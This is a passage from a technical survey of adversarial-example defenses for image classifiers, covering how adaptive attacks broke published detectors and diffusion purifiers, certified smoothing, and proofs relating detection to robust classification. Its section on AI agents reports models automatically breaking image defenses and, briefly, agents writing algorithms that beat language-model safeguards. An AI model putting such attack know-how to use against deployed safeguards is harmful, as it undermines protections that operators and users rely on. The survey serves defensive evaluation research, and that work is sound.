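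Kernel density estimation also worked only on MNIST, where it raised the change an attacker needed to make to 3.81, enough for people to start noticing. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial image had a higher density score than the original 80% of the time. A statistical test for whether two sets of images come from the same distribution also failed on CIFAR-10, finding no difference even with 10,000 images.

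Dropout did best of the ten defenses, and Carlini and Wagner called it the only one they hadn't completely broken. Their first attack on it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. They then sampled several fixed versions of the randomized network and looked for a change that fooled all of them at once, which succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the change had to be about five times as large but was still invisible.

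### Later detectors, attacked by outsiders

After this, designers began testing their detectors with adaptive attacks, but the attacks were often weak. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses, several of them detectors.

One was the noise-stability test of Roth and colleagues. Its score adds up two things: how readily noise tips the image into another class, and how confident the classifier is without noise. Standard attacks get at least one of these wrong. Some push the classifier to abnormally high confidence, while others stop just past the boundary, where a little noise tips the image back. Tramèr and colleagues took a natural image $x_t$ from another class and changed $x$ until its logits matched:

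$$\min_{x'} \|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

The detector had reportedly caught 71.4% of attacks, but it caught only 17% of these. A version with ten sources of noise ran the classifier thousands of times per image and caught just 10%, because it needed looser thresholds to avoid flagging too many clean images. When the attack also averaged over the noise, detection fell to zero.

Another detector required an image to be stable under noise and also close enough to a class boundary that a few attack steps would change its label. Standard attacks seem likely to fail one test or the other. The designers' own attack tried to optimize four separate terms at once. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a high-confidence adversarial image, then searched along the line between it and the original for a point that passed both tests. This reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector caught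 none of the adversarial images.

In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) explain why such combined attacks often fail. The usual method minimizes $\mathcal{L}(x') + \lambda g(x')$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss for reaching the target class and $g$ is the detector's score. If $\lambda$ is too high, the attack uses its budget to lower the detector's score further than necessary, while the classifier still gives the right answer. If $\lambda$ is too low, the attack fools the classifier but is detected. There may be no single value that works throughout the attack.

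They proposed two remedies. The selective attack works on the classifier until it is fooled, then on the detector, and switches back if the classifier recovers. The orthogonal attack also switches, but removes from each step the part that would affect the other goal. While working on the classifier, it follows

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} - \frac{\nabla \mathcal{L}\cdot\nabla g}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\,\nabla g$$

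which is at right angles to the detector's gradient, so a small step barely changes the detector's score.

They attacked four detectors that nobody had yet broken. The honeypot defense plants easy-to-find weaknesses in the classifier and detects attacks that use them. Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network on the classifier's activations. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier with a copy that receives a transformed image. The steganalysis detector checks for unusual relationships between neighbouring pixels.

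The table shows results from both papers. For the last four rows, the attack had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255. An attack counted as a success only if it produced the chosen wrong class and avoided detection.

| Detector | Measure | Designers' result | Outside attack |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Noise stability | Attacks detected | 71.4% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained detectors beside a classifier | Robust accuracy | 30% | 11% |
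| Adversarially trained detectors used as the classifier | Robust accuracy | 55% | 37% |
| Honeypot | Attack success | 2% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | Attack success | at most 13% | 83% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | Attack success | at most 9% | 93% |
| Steganalysis | Attack success | 3% | 99% |

With the usual budget, the last four attacks succeeded every time at a 5% false-positive rate. The steganalysis result is a little less direct than the others, because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that detector with a neural network in place of its original classifier and used only the simpler of its two feature sets.

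The adversarially trained detectors withstood attack best. Adversarial training generates attacks during training and teaches the network to handle them. This defense had one detector per class, and its designers had tested it with an attack that raised the scores of all the wrong classes at once, but Tramèr and colleagues needed to raise only one. They still couldn't reduce robust accuracy to zero, and they doubted that anyone could reduce it much further than they had. The better version of the defense kept 37% robust accuracy, which is below what ordinary adversarial training of a classifier achieves without a detector.

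### Why a second test costs the attacker so little

An attacker who already has to fool the classifier must meet one more condition to evade a detector. Near an image, a small change at right angles to the gradient of the detector's score barely changes that score. Restricting the attack to such changes rules out one of the 3,072 independent directions in a CIFAR-10 image.

If the classifier's gradient makes an angle $\theta$ with the detector's, a step of fixed ℓ2 length that avoids the detector's gradient keeps a fraction $\sin\theta$ of its effect on the classifier. At 60 degrees, that is 87%. At 170 degrees, where following one gradient almost exactly undoes the other, 17% is still left. Adding nine more detectors would remove at most nine more directions. Matching all ten logits of a natural image, as Tramèr and colleagues did, likewise means satisfying ten equations with 3,072 unknowns.

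This reasoning applies to small steps, but the gradients change direction as the image changes, and an attacker can run out of budget before satisfying both conditions. Bryniarski and colleagues found that the gradients often point in nearly opposite directions. A detector that kept them opposed everywhere within the budget would be hard to evade, so it makes sense to train detectors against attacks designed to fool them.

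### The detectors of 2025 and 2026

*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) sets up adversarial training as a contest in which an attacker keeps changing the images and the defender keeps adjusting the detector's weights. *Learning to Verify* (2026) reports results with and without such training, under an attack aimed at the detector. It uses AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random attacked image a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing would score 50%. With adversarial training, the AUC was 81.66% and the attack bypassed the detector 53.80% of the time. Without it, the AUC was 0.98%, meaning the detector nearly always scored attacked images lower than clean ones, and the bypass rate was 99.80%.

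This is real progress, but more than half of the attacks still evaded detection. The "signatures" the method is named after don't seem to explain the improvement, since a version without them had a higher AUC under attack.

*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes a detector that flags images whose representation changes inconsistently from one layer to the next. In the paper's test of a simultaneous attack on the detector and an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, robust accuracy was between 21% and 23% at a 5% false-positive rate.

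A detector can also be proven to catch every successful attack up to a given size. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses networks whose outputs provably can't change faster than their inputs. If an attacker pushes an image across a class boundary by changing it by at most ε, the new class's score can lead the runner-up's by only a limited amount. The defender rejects every image whose lead is within that limit, which catches every successful ℓ2 attack of size ε or less. But clean images near a boundary also have small leads, so the false-positive rate climbs as ε grows.

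Several new detectors protect vision-language models such as CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) averages scores from several of CLIP's layers and uses a second classifier to check each alarm. It caught 99.97% of successful attacks and raised 27 false alarms on 100,000 normal images, while the strongest competitor caught 95.56% with 89 false alarms. If one image in 10,000 were hostile, about 27% of VoteAlign's alarms would be real, against about 1% for a detector with a 1% false-positive rate. Every detector was tested on the same attacked images, made with a standard 40-step gradient attack, so the images weren't tailored to VoteAlign.

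Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, compare an image with many text prompts and look for an unusual pattern in the model's responses. Their detector kept much of its performance on attacks it hadn't been trained on, and they tested it against attackers who knew about it.

Designers now commonly run such tests, though the tests vary in strength. *GraphRectify* (2026), which adapts a detector built for one network to another, includes attacks that target the classifier and detector jointly. The attack in *USAD* (2026) maximizes the classifier's loss minus the detection statistic, weighted equally. Bryniarski and colleagues found that fixed sums of this kind can waste an attacker's perturbation budget, so a good result against this attack would be weak evidence that the detector is robust.

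As of early December 2026, no outside team appears to have published an attack on any of these newer detectors, most of which are less than a year old. Outside tests can also reveal problems that have little to do with adaptive attacks. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) re-tested AmI, an older detector for face recognition, on 6,705 adversarial images and found that its high detection rate came from tuning a single setting.

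### AI agents that break defenses

Attacks from outside have been scarce partly because each one takes an expert's time. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that nobody could automate the work, but AI agents can now do some of it.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 51 implementations of published image defenses, including detectors, and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent gets a defense's code and 1,000 images and has to produce attacked versions of the images within a fixed budget. It breaks the defense if accuracy on the attacked images is less than half the accuracy on clean images.

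The researchers had the agent work in four stages: run the defense, make it differentiable so that gradients can pass through it, try a one-step attack, and extend that to many steps. In their first results, the best model on the published defenses, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 running, made 22 differentiable and broke 11. No model broke any of the 16 written in an obsolete version of the TensorFlow library. The models kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version, so the old software protected these defenses more than their design did. The attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, depending on the model.

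In the version published in July 2025, Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defenses and 79% of the simplified ones. An ensemble of agents broke 37% and 87%. These are the latest scores available, but agents have since become much better at long programming tasks, so current ones could probably break more. The benchmark can't establish whether a particular defense works, because some implementations are simplified or use poor settings.

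Agents can also invent attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), they wrote algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, though the algorithms targeted language models' safeguards rather than image detectors.

### The case for using a detector anyway

Many real attackers, like the phishers in NIST's example, haven't adapted to any detector. Tramèr and colleagues consider stopping such attackers uninteresting as research because it isn't hard. A company choosing a filter may care more about how many of its attackers are like this.

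A detector can also make an attack harder, as dropout did by requiring a change five times as large. But computing time is a modest obstacle. Bryniarski and colleagues needed a few minutes on one graphics processor for their CIFAR-10 attacks and a few hours for ImageNet. Some detectors require more computing from the defender, such as the noise test that runs the classifier thousands of times on every image.

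A stronger argument for detection is that attackers have limited access to a model in use. Most of these attacks use gradients from the classifier and the detector, which the user of an online service can't see. An attacker can instead submit thousands of slightly different versions of an image and learn from the answers. A stateful detector stores past queries and flags a series of similar ones. In one comparison in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), two query-based attacks succeeded 35% and 55% of the time against Blacklight, an earlier stateful detector, and never against the paper's new detector. An adaptive attack called OARS got past the new detector, but only by adding a lot of visible noise.

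An attacker can avoid sending suspicious queries by building a substitute model and attacking that instead. Carlini and Wagner tested this with a limited-knowledge attacker, who trained a substitute on half of the MNIST data while the defender used the other half. Against a classifier with an extra class for adversarial images, 98% of the attacks carried over, with changes only 4% larger than those needed to fool an undefended classifier. That attacker had data of the same kind and knew how the defender had trained the model. Tramèr and colleagues found that attacks carried over from a substitute typically succeed less than half the time and depend on the substitute being very similar to the target. A defender therefore gets some protection while the model, the detector and the training data stay private.

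## Does cleaning the image work better than flagging it?

Cleaning images protects a classifier from an informed attacker better than most detectors do, but training the classifier to resist attacks works better still. With DiffPure, the best-studied purifier, a classifier still labels about 42% to 46% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under careful attacks with the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. At that limit, attackers beat the honeypot defense and three other detectors every time. The best adversarially trained classifier on a standard leaderboard labels about 75% of images correctly under attack.

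Purification applies a transformation $T$ to an image $x$ before passing it to a classifier $f$, so the system outputs $f(T(x))$. The system classifies every image, but $T$ also removes detail from clean images, which lowers accuracy somewhat.

### Compressing, rounding and smoothing

The simplest purifiers are ordinary image operations. JPEG compression discards fine detail, smoothing replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, and reducing the colour depth rounds each colour value to one of a few levels. Feature squeezing uses some of these operations to build a detector.

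Rounding pixel values can leave a small attack about as strong as before if the classifier adds up many small effects, like the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues. Suppose there are eight levels, spaced 0.143 apart, and the attacker changes every value by 8/255, or 0.031. If the original values are evenly spread, rounding hides the change in about 78% of them. The other 22% cross a rounding threshold and jump a whole level, which is 4.6 times the attacker's change. The average change is still 0.031, so the effects add up to about the same total.

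### Redrawing the image

A generative model can replace the image with a similar one that looks more like its training data. MagNet passes the image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, after training on clean images only. PixelDefend uses a model that predicts each pixel from the earlier ones, and nudges unlikely pixel values towards likelier ones. Defense-GAN has a generator $G$ that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image, and it searches for the closest image that $G$ can draw:

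$$T(x) = G(z^*), \qquad z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2^2$$

This defense depends on $G$ being unable to reproduce the attacker's changes. But $G$ may also be unable to reproduce some legitimate images, because generators of this type often fail to cover all of their training data.

### Why early tests were too favourable

Most attacks follow a gradient. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes a small step that raises the classifier's loss $L$ on the correct label $y$:

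$$x_{i+1} = \Pi\big(x_i + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(f(T(x_i)), y)\big)$$

The constant $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves the image back inside the budget after each step. A purifier can make this gradient useless even though many successful attack images still exist. The test then fails to find them, so the defense looks robust.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways this happens. Gradients can be shattered, as with rounding, which has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. They can be random, because the purifier adds noise that changes the gradient's direction each time. They can also vanish or explode when the purifier has many steps, because computing the gradient means multiplying many derivatives together.

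An attacker has a remedy for each of the first two. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real purifier but computes the gradient through a smooth substitute. Usually the substitute just returns the image unchanged. This works for JPEG and smoothing because, as *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found, they leave an image close to how it was. Against randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over $H$ runs of the purifier, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT):

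$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_T[L(f(T(x)), y)] \approx \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \nabla_x L(f(T_h(x)), y)$$

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from one conference and reported that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) lists PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 95% on clean images and 9% under an attack that uses BPDA.

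### Nine defenses, tested again

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tested nine defenses that do extra optimization on each image at inference time. Seven purify the image and two adjust the classifier. None significantly improved on static defenses, which keep the classifier's weights and inputs fixed, and four weakened an already robust classifier. All nine slowed inference, by factors of 2 to 518.

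The table shows five of the purifiers on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

| Purifier | Inference time | Reported robust accuracy | Re-tested | Same classifier without it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Raises the classifier's confidence | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Lowers a detector's score | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Restores natural image structure | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Makes altered copies agree | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
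| Adds noise, then denoises | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

The first purifier changes the image to make the classifier more confident in its initial answer, so it can't correct a wrong one. But it does flatten the loss, which leaves gradient attacks without a useful gradient. Croce and colleagues used an attack that relies only on the final label, and it worked equally well with and without the purifier.

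The second uses a detector to purify images. It trains a network to recognize hostile images, then alters each input until that network's score drops. An attacker who can fool the detector can also disrupt the cleaning, and in this case the classifier performed better without the defense.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss prove in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* that extra computation can strengthen a defense on specially constructed tasks. The last purifier in the table, a forerunner of diffusion purification, gave an otherwise undefended classifier some robustness, though far less than its designers had reported.

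### Adding noise and taking it away

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images a little at a time. To generate a new picture, it starts from pure noise. DiffPure, the method of Nie and colleagues, instead starts from the suspect image with some noise on top:

1. Choose a noise level $t^*$ between 0 (no noise) and 1 (pure noise).
2. Shrink the pixel values slightly and add random Gaussian noise $\xi$, giving $x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\xi$. The number $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t^*$ rises.
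3. Run the diffusion model's denoising process from $t^*$ back to 0.
4. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

The defender can use an existing diffusion model and classifier, and doesn't need to know the type of attack in advance. With a common noise schedule, $\alpha$ is about 0.90 at $t^* = 0.1$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 0.16, five times the largest change to any pixel value under an attack budget of 8/255.

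More noise hides more of the attack. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images move steadily closer together as noise is added to both. They also proved a limit, which holds with high probability, on how far the purified image $\hat x$ can end up from the clean image $x$:

$$\|\hat x - x\| \le \|\delta\| + C_1\sqrt{1/\alpha - 1} + C_2 \log(1/\alpha)$$

Here $\delta$ is the attacker's change, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ don't depend on the noise level. The last two terms grow as $\alpha$ falls, so more noise can do more damage to the content. In their experiments, the best $t^*$ was between 0.075 and 0.15, depending on the attack. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) varied $t^*$ from 0.03 to 0.3. As $t^*$ increased, accuracy on clean images fell throughout, while robust accuracy rose until about 0.2 and then fell too.

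Steering the denoiser towards the input image preserves more of the image's content, but it also preserves the attack. Lee and Kim found that with GDMP, a purifier that uses this steering, clean accuracy rose from 87.7% without steering to 93.8% with the strongest version they tried, while robust accuracy fell from 38.4% to 6.9%. *NADD* (2026) still treats this trade-off as a limit on existing purifiers.

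### DiffPure's shrinking score

Nie and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained classifier of the same architecture without extra training data. They used an adaptive attack, but its gradient was hard to compute accurately. The usual method stores every intermediate step of the denoising, which takes too much memory. They instead used the adjoint method, which reconstructs the gradient by solving a second equation and depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver.

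Lee and Kim attacked a version of the purifier with fewer denoising steps, so that they could compute its gradient directly. They also found that PGD with EOT worked better than AutoAttack, the standard attack suite for static classifiers, which Nie and colleagues had used. Together these changes lowered DiffPure's accuracy under attack to 46.84%.

Later tests used exact gradients. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, save only the image at each step and recompute everything else as needed, which keeps memory use constant but roughly doubles the running time. *ADBM* (2024) uses the same technique. The strictest test is in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), which gives the attacker the random numbers that the purifier will use.

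| Year | How the test attacked DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---:|
| 2022 | Adjoint gradients | 70.64% |
| 2023 | Gradients of a shortened purifier | 46.84% |
| 2024 | Exact gradients | 45.83% |
| 2026 | Exact gradients, one purification per image | 45.69% |
| 2026 | Exact gradients, 50 purifications combined | 42.75% |
| 2024 | Attacker knows the random numbers | 16.8% |

Most of these tests used about 500 images, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance. But three groups using different code got close to 46%, which makes that figure fairly believable for a single purification.

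Robust accuracy fell further for other purifiers. An energy-based model that cleans an image in 1,500 small random steps had a reported robust accuracy of 54.9%, but Du and colleagues measured 6.08%. On only 100 ImageNet images, with a budget of 4/255, they reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy from a reported 40.93% to 22% with one classifier and from 44.39% to 34% with another.

BPDA would not have revealed any of this, since Du and colleagues found that it left DiffPure with 86% robust accuracy in the same CIFAR-10 setting. BPDA computes gradients as if the purifier returned the image unchanged, which gives a poor gradient here because a diffusion purifier changes even clean images a lot.

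A bad test can also make a purifier look weaker than it is. *DiffAttack* (2023) reported a robust accuracy of 46.88% for DiffPure. When Du and colleagues re-ran that attack and scored each image with 50 fresh purifications, they got 61.57%. They warn against counting an image as broken as soon as it is misclassified in one random run.

### What the purifier is really doing

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that DiffPure moved attacked CIFAR-10 images further from the clean originals, which contradicts the natural explanation that it works by moving them closer. The attacked images were an ℓ2 distance of about 1.1 from the clean ones, and the purified images were about 3.6 away. By a standard measure of visual similarity, the purified images also looked less like the clean ones than the attacked images did.

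Most of this movement is random. When Liu and Wei purified nearby versions of an image, the purifier's noise affected the result about 170 times as much as the differences between the versions did. With the noise held constant, the purifier shrank a neighbourhood of radius 1.0 to a radius of 0.24. So the purifier shrinks an attack and also moves the whole neighbourhood somewhere the attacker can't predict.

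How much the randomness helps depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Keeping the random numbers secret is easy, and Croce and colleagues don't let their attackers see them, so the 16.8% result is too pessimistic for a single attempt. But an attacker may be able to submit the same image repeatedly. If it fools the system in 10% of random runs, ten submissions have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that tests with one attempt per image underestimate the risk from repeated attempts. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) concludes that diffusion purification "collapses" once a test accounts for this risk, and also argues that a gradient attack effectively targets the diffusion model itself, which then produces hostile images.

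The defender can combine many purifications of each image, which makes lucky runs less useful to an attacker. Du and colleagues combined 50, which also raised clean accuracy from 89% to 93% but took 50 times as much computation per image.

Newer purifiers create new ways for an attack to compute the wrong gradient. Some run their own optimization on each image, and *TARO* (2026) points out that a default software setting makes an attack treat part of that process as a constant. The attack then runs normally but doesn't follow the true gradient. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers on web pages shown to AI agents, using an attack that follows the gradient through the whole defense. Running the attack for longer on 20 of those pages lowered one purifier's accuracy by another 15 points and a second one's by only 2.5.

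These tests also take a lot of computing. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes spending about 2,000 GPU hours on an attack that trained another network to imitate a diffusion purifier. That attack failed, but a direct attack on a weaker purifier with only nine denoising steps succeeded after two days on two GPUs. Needing that much computing might deter a casual attacker, but a purifier protected mainly by how much computing its gradient takes will get weaker as computing gets cheaper.

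### Compared with adversarial training

Adversarially trained classifiers don't have most of these problems. They are usually deterministic and their gradients are easy to compute, so standard attacks test them reasonably well. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects 186 of them from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. The highest robust accuracy among them is 75.28% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 62.12% on ImageNet at 4/255. The newest entries date from 2024, so better classifiers may exist.

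Those leaders use larger networks than the DiffPure tests did. Lee and Kim compare defenses with the same architecture under a PGD attack on CIFAR-10. They list 66.01% accuracy for the best adversarially trained classifier, about 19 points above DiffPure. Their own purifier, which cleans each image eight times and uses less noise in the early rounds, did better than DiffPure but reached only 55.82%.

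Results on ImageNet looked more promising. Their purifier had 42.15% robust accuracy, compared with 39.11% for an adversarially trained classifier of the same type. This result is hard to rely on, however, because the attack ran for only 20 steps. DiffPure had 38.71% robust accuracy in the same comparison, but 22% when Du and colleagues attacked it with exact gradients.

That lead may not survive a stronger test.

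Putting a purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier can make it less robust. Nie and colleagues had reported that the combination helped, but under Lee and Kim's attack, one such classifier had 69.03% robust accuracy alone, 58.24% behind a purifier with $t^* = 0.1$, and 52.97% with $t^* = 0.2$.

Adversarial training also has drawbacks. The leading adversarially trained classifier on CIFAR-10 gets 93.6% of clean images right, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. On ImageNet the figures are 78.8% and 91.0%. Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of attack used in training. Nie and colleagues cite a classifier trained against ℓ∞ attacks that kept 49.0% robust accuracy against them but only 4.8% against an attack that slightly warps the image. DiffPure kept 55.0% against the warping attack. The DiffPure figure comes from the adjoint method and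 is probably too high, but the gap is large enough that purification may still be the better choice when the defender can't predict the attack.

### A purifier with a guarantee

Randomized smoothing also adds noise, but it comes with a proof that no attack within a certain distance can change the answer. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Suppose that answer has probability $p_A$ over the random noise, with $p_A$ above one half. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that the answer stays the same for every change with an ℓ2 norm below

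$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If $\sigma = 0.25$ and 99% of noisy copies get the same answer, then $R = 0.25 \times 2.33 \approx 0.58$.

The proof uses the same fact about half-spaces that makes adversarial examples hard to avoid in the Gaussian model. The attacker's change $\delta$ shifts every noisy copy by the same amount. In the worst case, the classifier's boundary is a plane perpendicular to the shift, and the probability falls from $p_A$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. This stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2$ is less than $R$. The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works or how the attacker chose $\delta$, so misleading gradients can't inflate the result.

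An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy images, which makes $p_A$ low. The defender can retrain it on noisy images or put a denoiser in front of it. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and others put an existing diffusion model in front of an existing classifier as the denoiser, and certified that 71% of ImageNet images would be classified correctly under any perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.5.

DiffPure also adds Gaussian noise, so a majority vote over many DiffPure runs gets the same kind of guarantee. At $t^* = 0.1$, the noise is equivalent to a $\sigma$ of about 0.17, which gives a radius of about 0.4 if 99% of runs agree. The successful attacks on DiffPure don't contradict the theorem, because an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows ℓ2 changes of up to 1.74 on CIFAR-10, which is larger than that radius.

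The guarantee covers little for large images. By the same conversion, a radius of 0.5 on an ImageNet crop covers an attack that changes every number by a third of one brightness level, while the usual ℓ∞ budget allows four levels. For a given $p_A$, a larger $\sigma$ extends the radius, but it also hides more of the content, which lowers $p_A$.

The defender also has to estimate $p_A$ by sampling. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the defender can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that $p_A$ is at least 0.99993. That limits the radius to about 3.8$\sigma$, or 0.95 when $\sigma = 0.25$, and takes 100,000 classifier runs for one image.

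A certified answer can still be wrong, since the theorem guarantees only that the answer won't change. If an attacker has poisoned the classifier's training data, the guarantee applies to whatever the classifier learned from them. The guarantee also doesn't cover small but conspicuous changes such as a sticker, because changing even a single number in the image from 0 to 1 exceeds the radius of 0.58.

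## Is detecting an attack easier than withstanding it?

Detecting adversarial images is easier than classifying them correctly, but in one sense only by a factor of two. A defender could convert any detector that handles changes up to a certain size into a classifier that handles changes half as large. The classifier would take far too long to run, so the result mainly helps in judging whether a detector's reported performance is believable. Related theorems cover poisoned training data and attackers with limited computing power. Some apply to image classification, and others concern tasks that researchers invented for the proofs.

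### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, treats a detector as a classifier $f$ with one extra output, ⊥, which means that it rejects the image. The detector is robust on an image $x$ with correct label $y$, at distance ε, if

$$f(x) = y \quad \text{and} \quad f(\hat x) \in \{y, \bot\} \ \text{ for every } \hat x \text{ with } d(x, \hat x) \le \epsilon$$

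Here $d$ is the distance between two images, for example in the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. The first condition rules out a detector that rejects everything. The detector's robust accuracy with detection is the share of images that meet both conditions.

Tramèr proves that a detector with a given robust accuracy at distance ε yields an ordinary classifier with at least the same robust accuracy at distance ε/2. The classifier handles an incoming image $\hat x$ in two steps:

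1. Run the detector. If it returns a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat x$, search all the images within ε/2 of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that image. If there is none, guess.

To see why this works, suppose the detector is robust on $x$ at distance ε and an attacker has moved $x$ to $\hat x$, at most ε/2 away. If the detector gives $\hat x$ a label, the label is correct. If it rejects $\hat x$, the search will find something, because the original image $x$ is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. The search may return some other image $x'$, but by the triangle inequality

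$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat x) + d(\hat x, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

so the detector's label for $x'$ is also correct.

Error-correcting codes work the same way. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, so the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because turning one valid message into the other takes three flips. But the receiver can correct only one flipped bit, by choosing the nearest valid message. In Tramèr's construction, clean images correspond to valid messages and the attacker's changes to flipped bits.

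The converse also holds. Given a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2, the defender can build a detector for distance ε by searching within ε/2 of each incoming image and rejecting it if any image there gets a different label. Suppose this detector accepted an attacked image $\hat x$ with the wrong label. The point halfway between $x$ and $\hat x$ would then have the wrong label too, although it is within ε/2 of $x$, so the classifier wasn't robust on $x$ after all. (Such a halfway point always exists for the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.)

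This second construction reduces accuracy on clean images, because the detector rejects every clean image on which the classifier isn't robust. The best CIFAR-10 classifier on the RobustBench leaderboard has about 75% robust accuracy at 8/255. The construction would turn it into a detector with the same robust accuracy at 16/255, but accuracy on clean images would fall from 93.6% to about 75%.

Both constructions require a search that nobody can carry out exactly. Within 4/255 of a CIFAR-10 image, each of the 3,072 numbers can take up to nine values, which allows about $10^{2931}$ images. The purifier that lowers a detector's score resembles a version of the first construction that takes less computation, but the theorem gives no guarantee when the detector is easy to fool.

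The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The size of an adversarial patch, such as a sticker, doesn't obey it if size means the smallest single patch that covers all the changed pixels. Two small stickers in opposite corners can be added in two small steps, but a single patch covering both would fill the whole image. The proof therefore doesn't establish how much easier, if at all, it is to detect stickers than to classify images correctly despite them.

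### Checking published detectors

Tramèr illustrates the theorem with two made-up defenses for CIFAR-10: a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 and a detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best classifier at 4/255 had reached about 79% without extra training data, so a reader who knew this would doubt the first result. The second result implies the first, though it sounds more modest because many people assume that detection is easier.

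He then applied this test to 14 published detectors. Most papers report error rates instead of robust accuracy, so he used the bound

$$\text{robust accuracy with detection} \ge 1 - (\text{FPR} + \text{FNR} + \text{clean error})$$

where FPR is the false-positive rate and FNR is the share of attacks that the detector misses. The detector of Raghuram and colleagues, which combines evidence from all of a network's layers, is a typical case. On CIFAR-10 it wrongly flagged at most 20% of clean images and missed at most 19% of adaptive attacks with an ℓ2 size of up to 4, and the classifier's ordinary error was 5%. These figures imply a robust accuracy of at least 56% at distance 4, and therefore a classifier with at least 56% at distance 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had 10%.

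The table shows this detector and five others, identified by the quantity they measure.

| Detector | Dataset | Attack size (ε) | Implied accuracy at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST | ℓ2, 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Evidence from all layers | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Kernel density and dropout | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
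| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Noise stability | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the reported results implied a classifier more robust than any known at the time, though none of the papers mentioned this. Raghuram and colleagues also reported results on MNIST for attacks of size 8.9. That is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could replace one digit with another.

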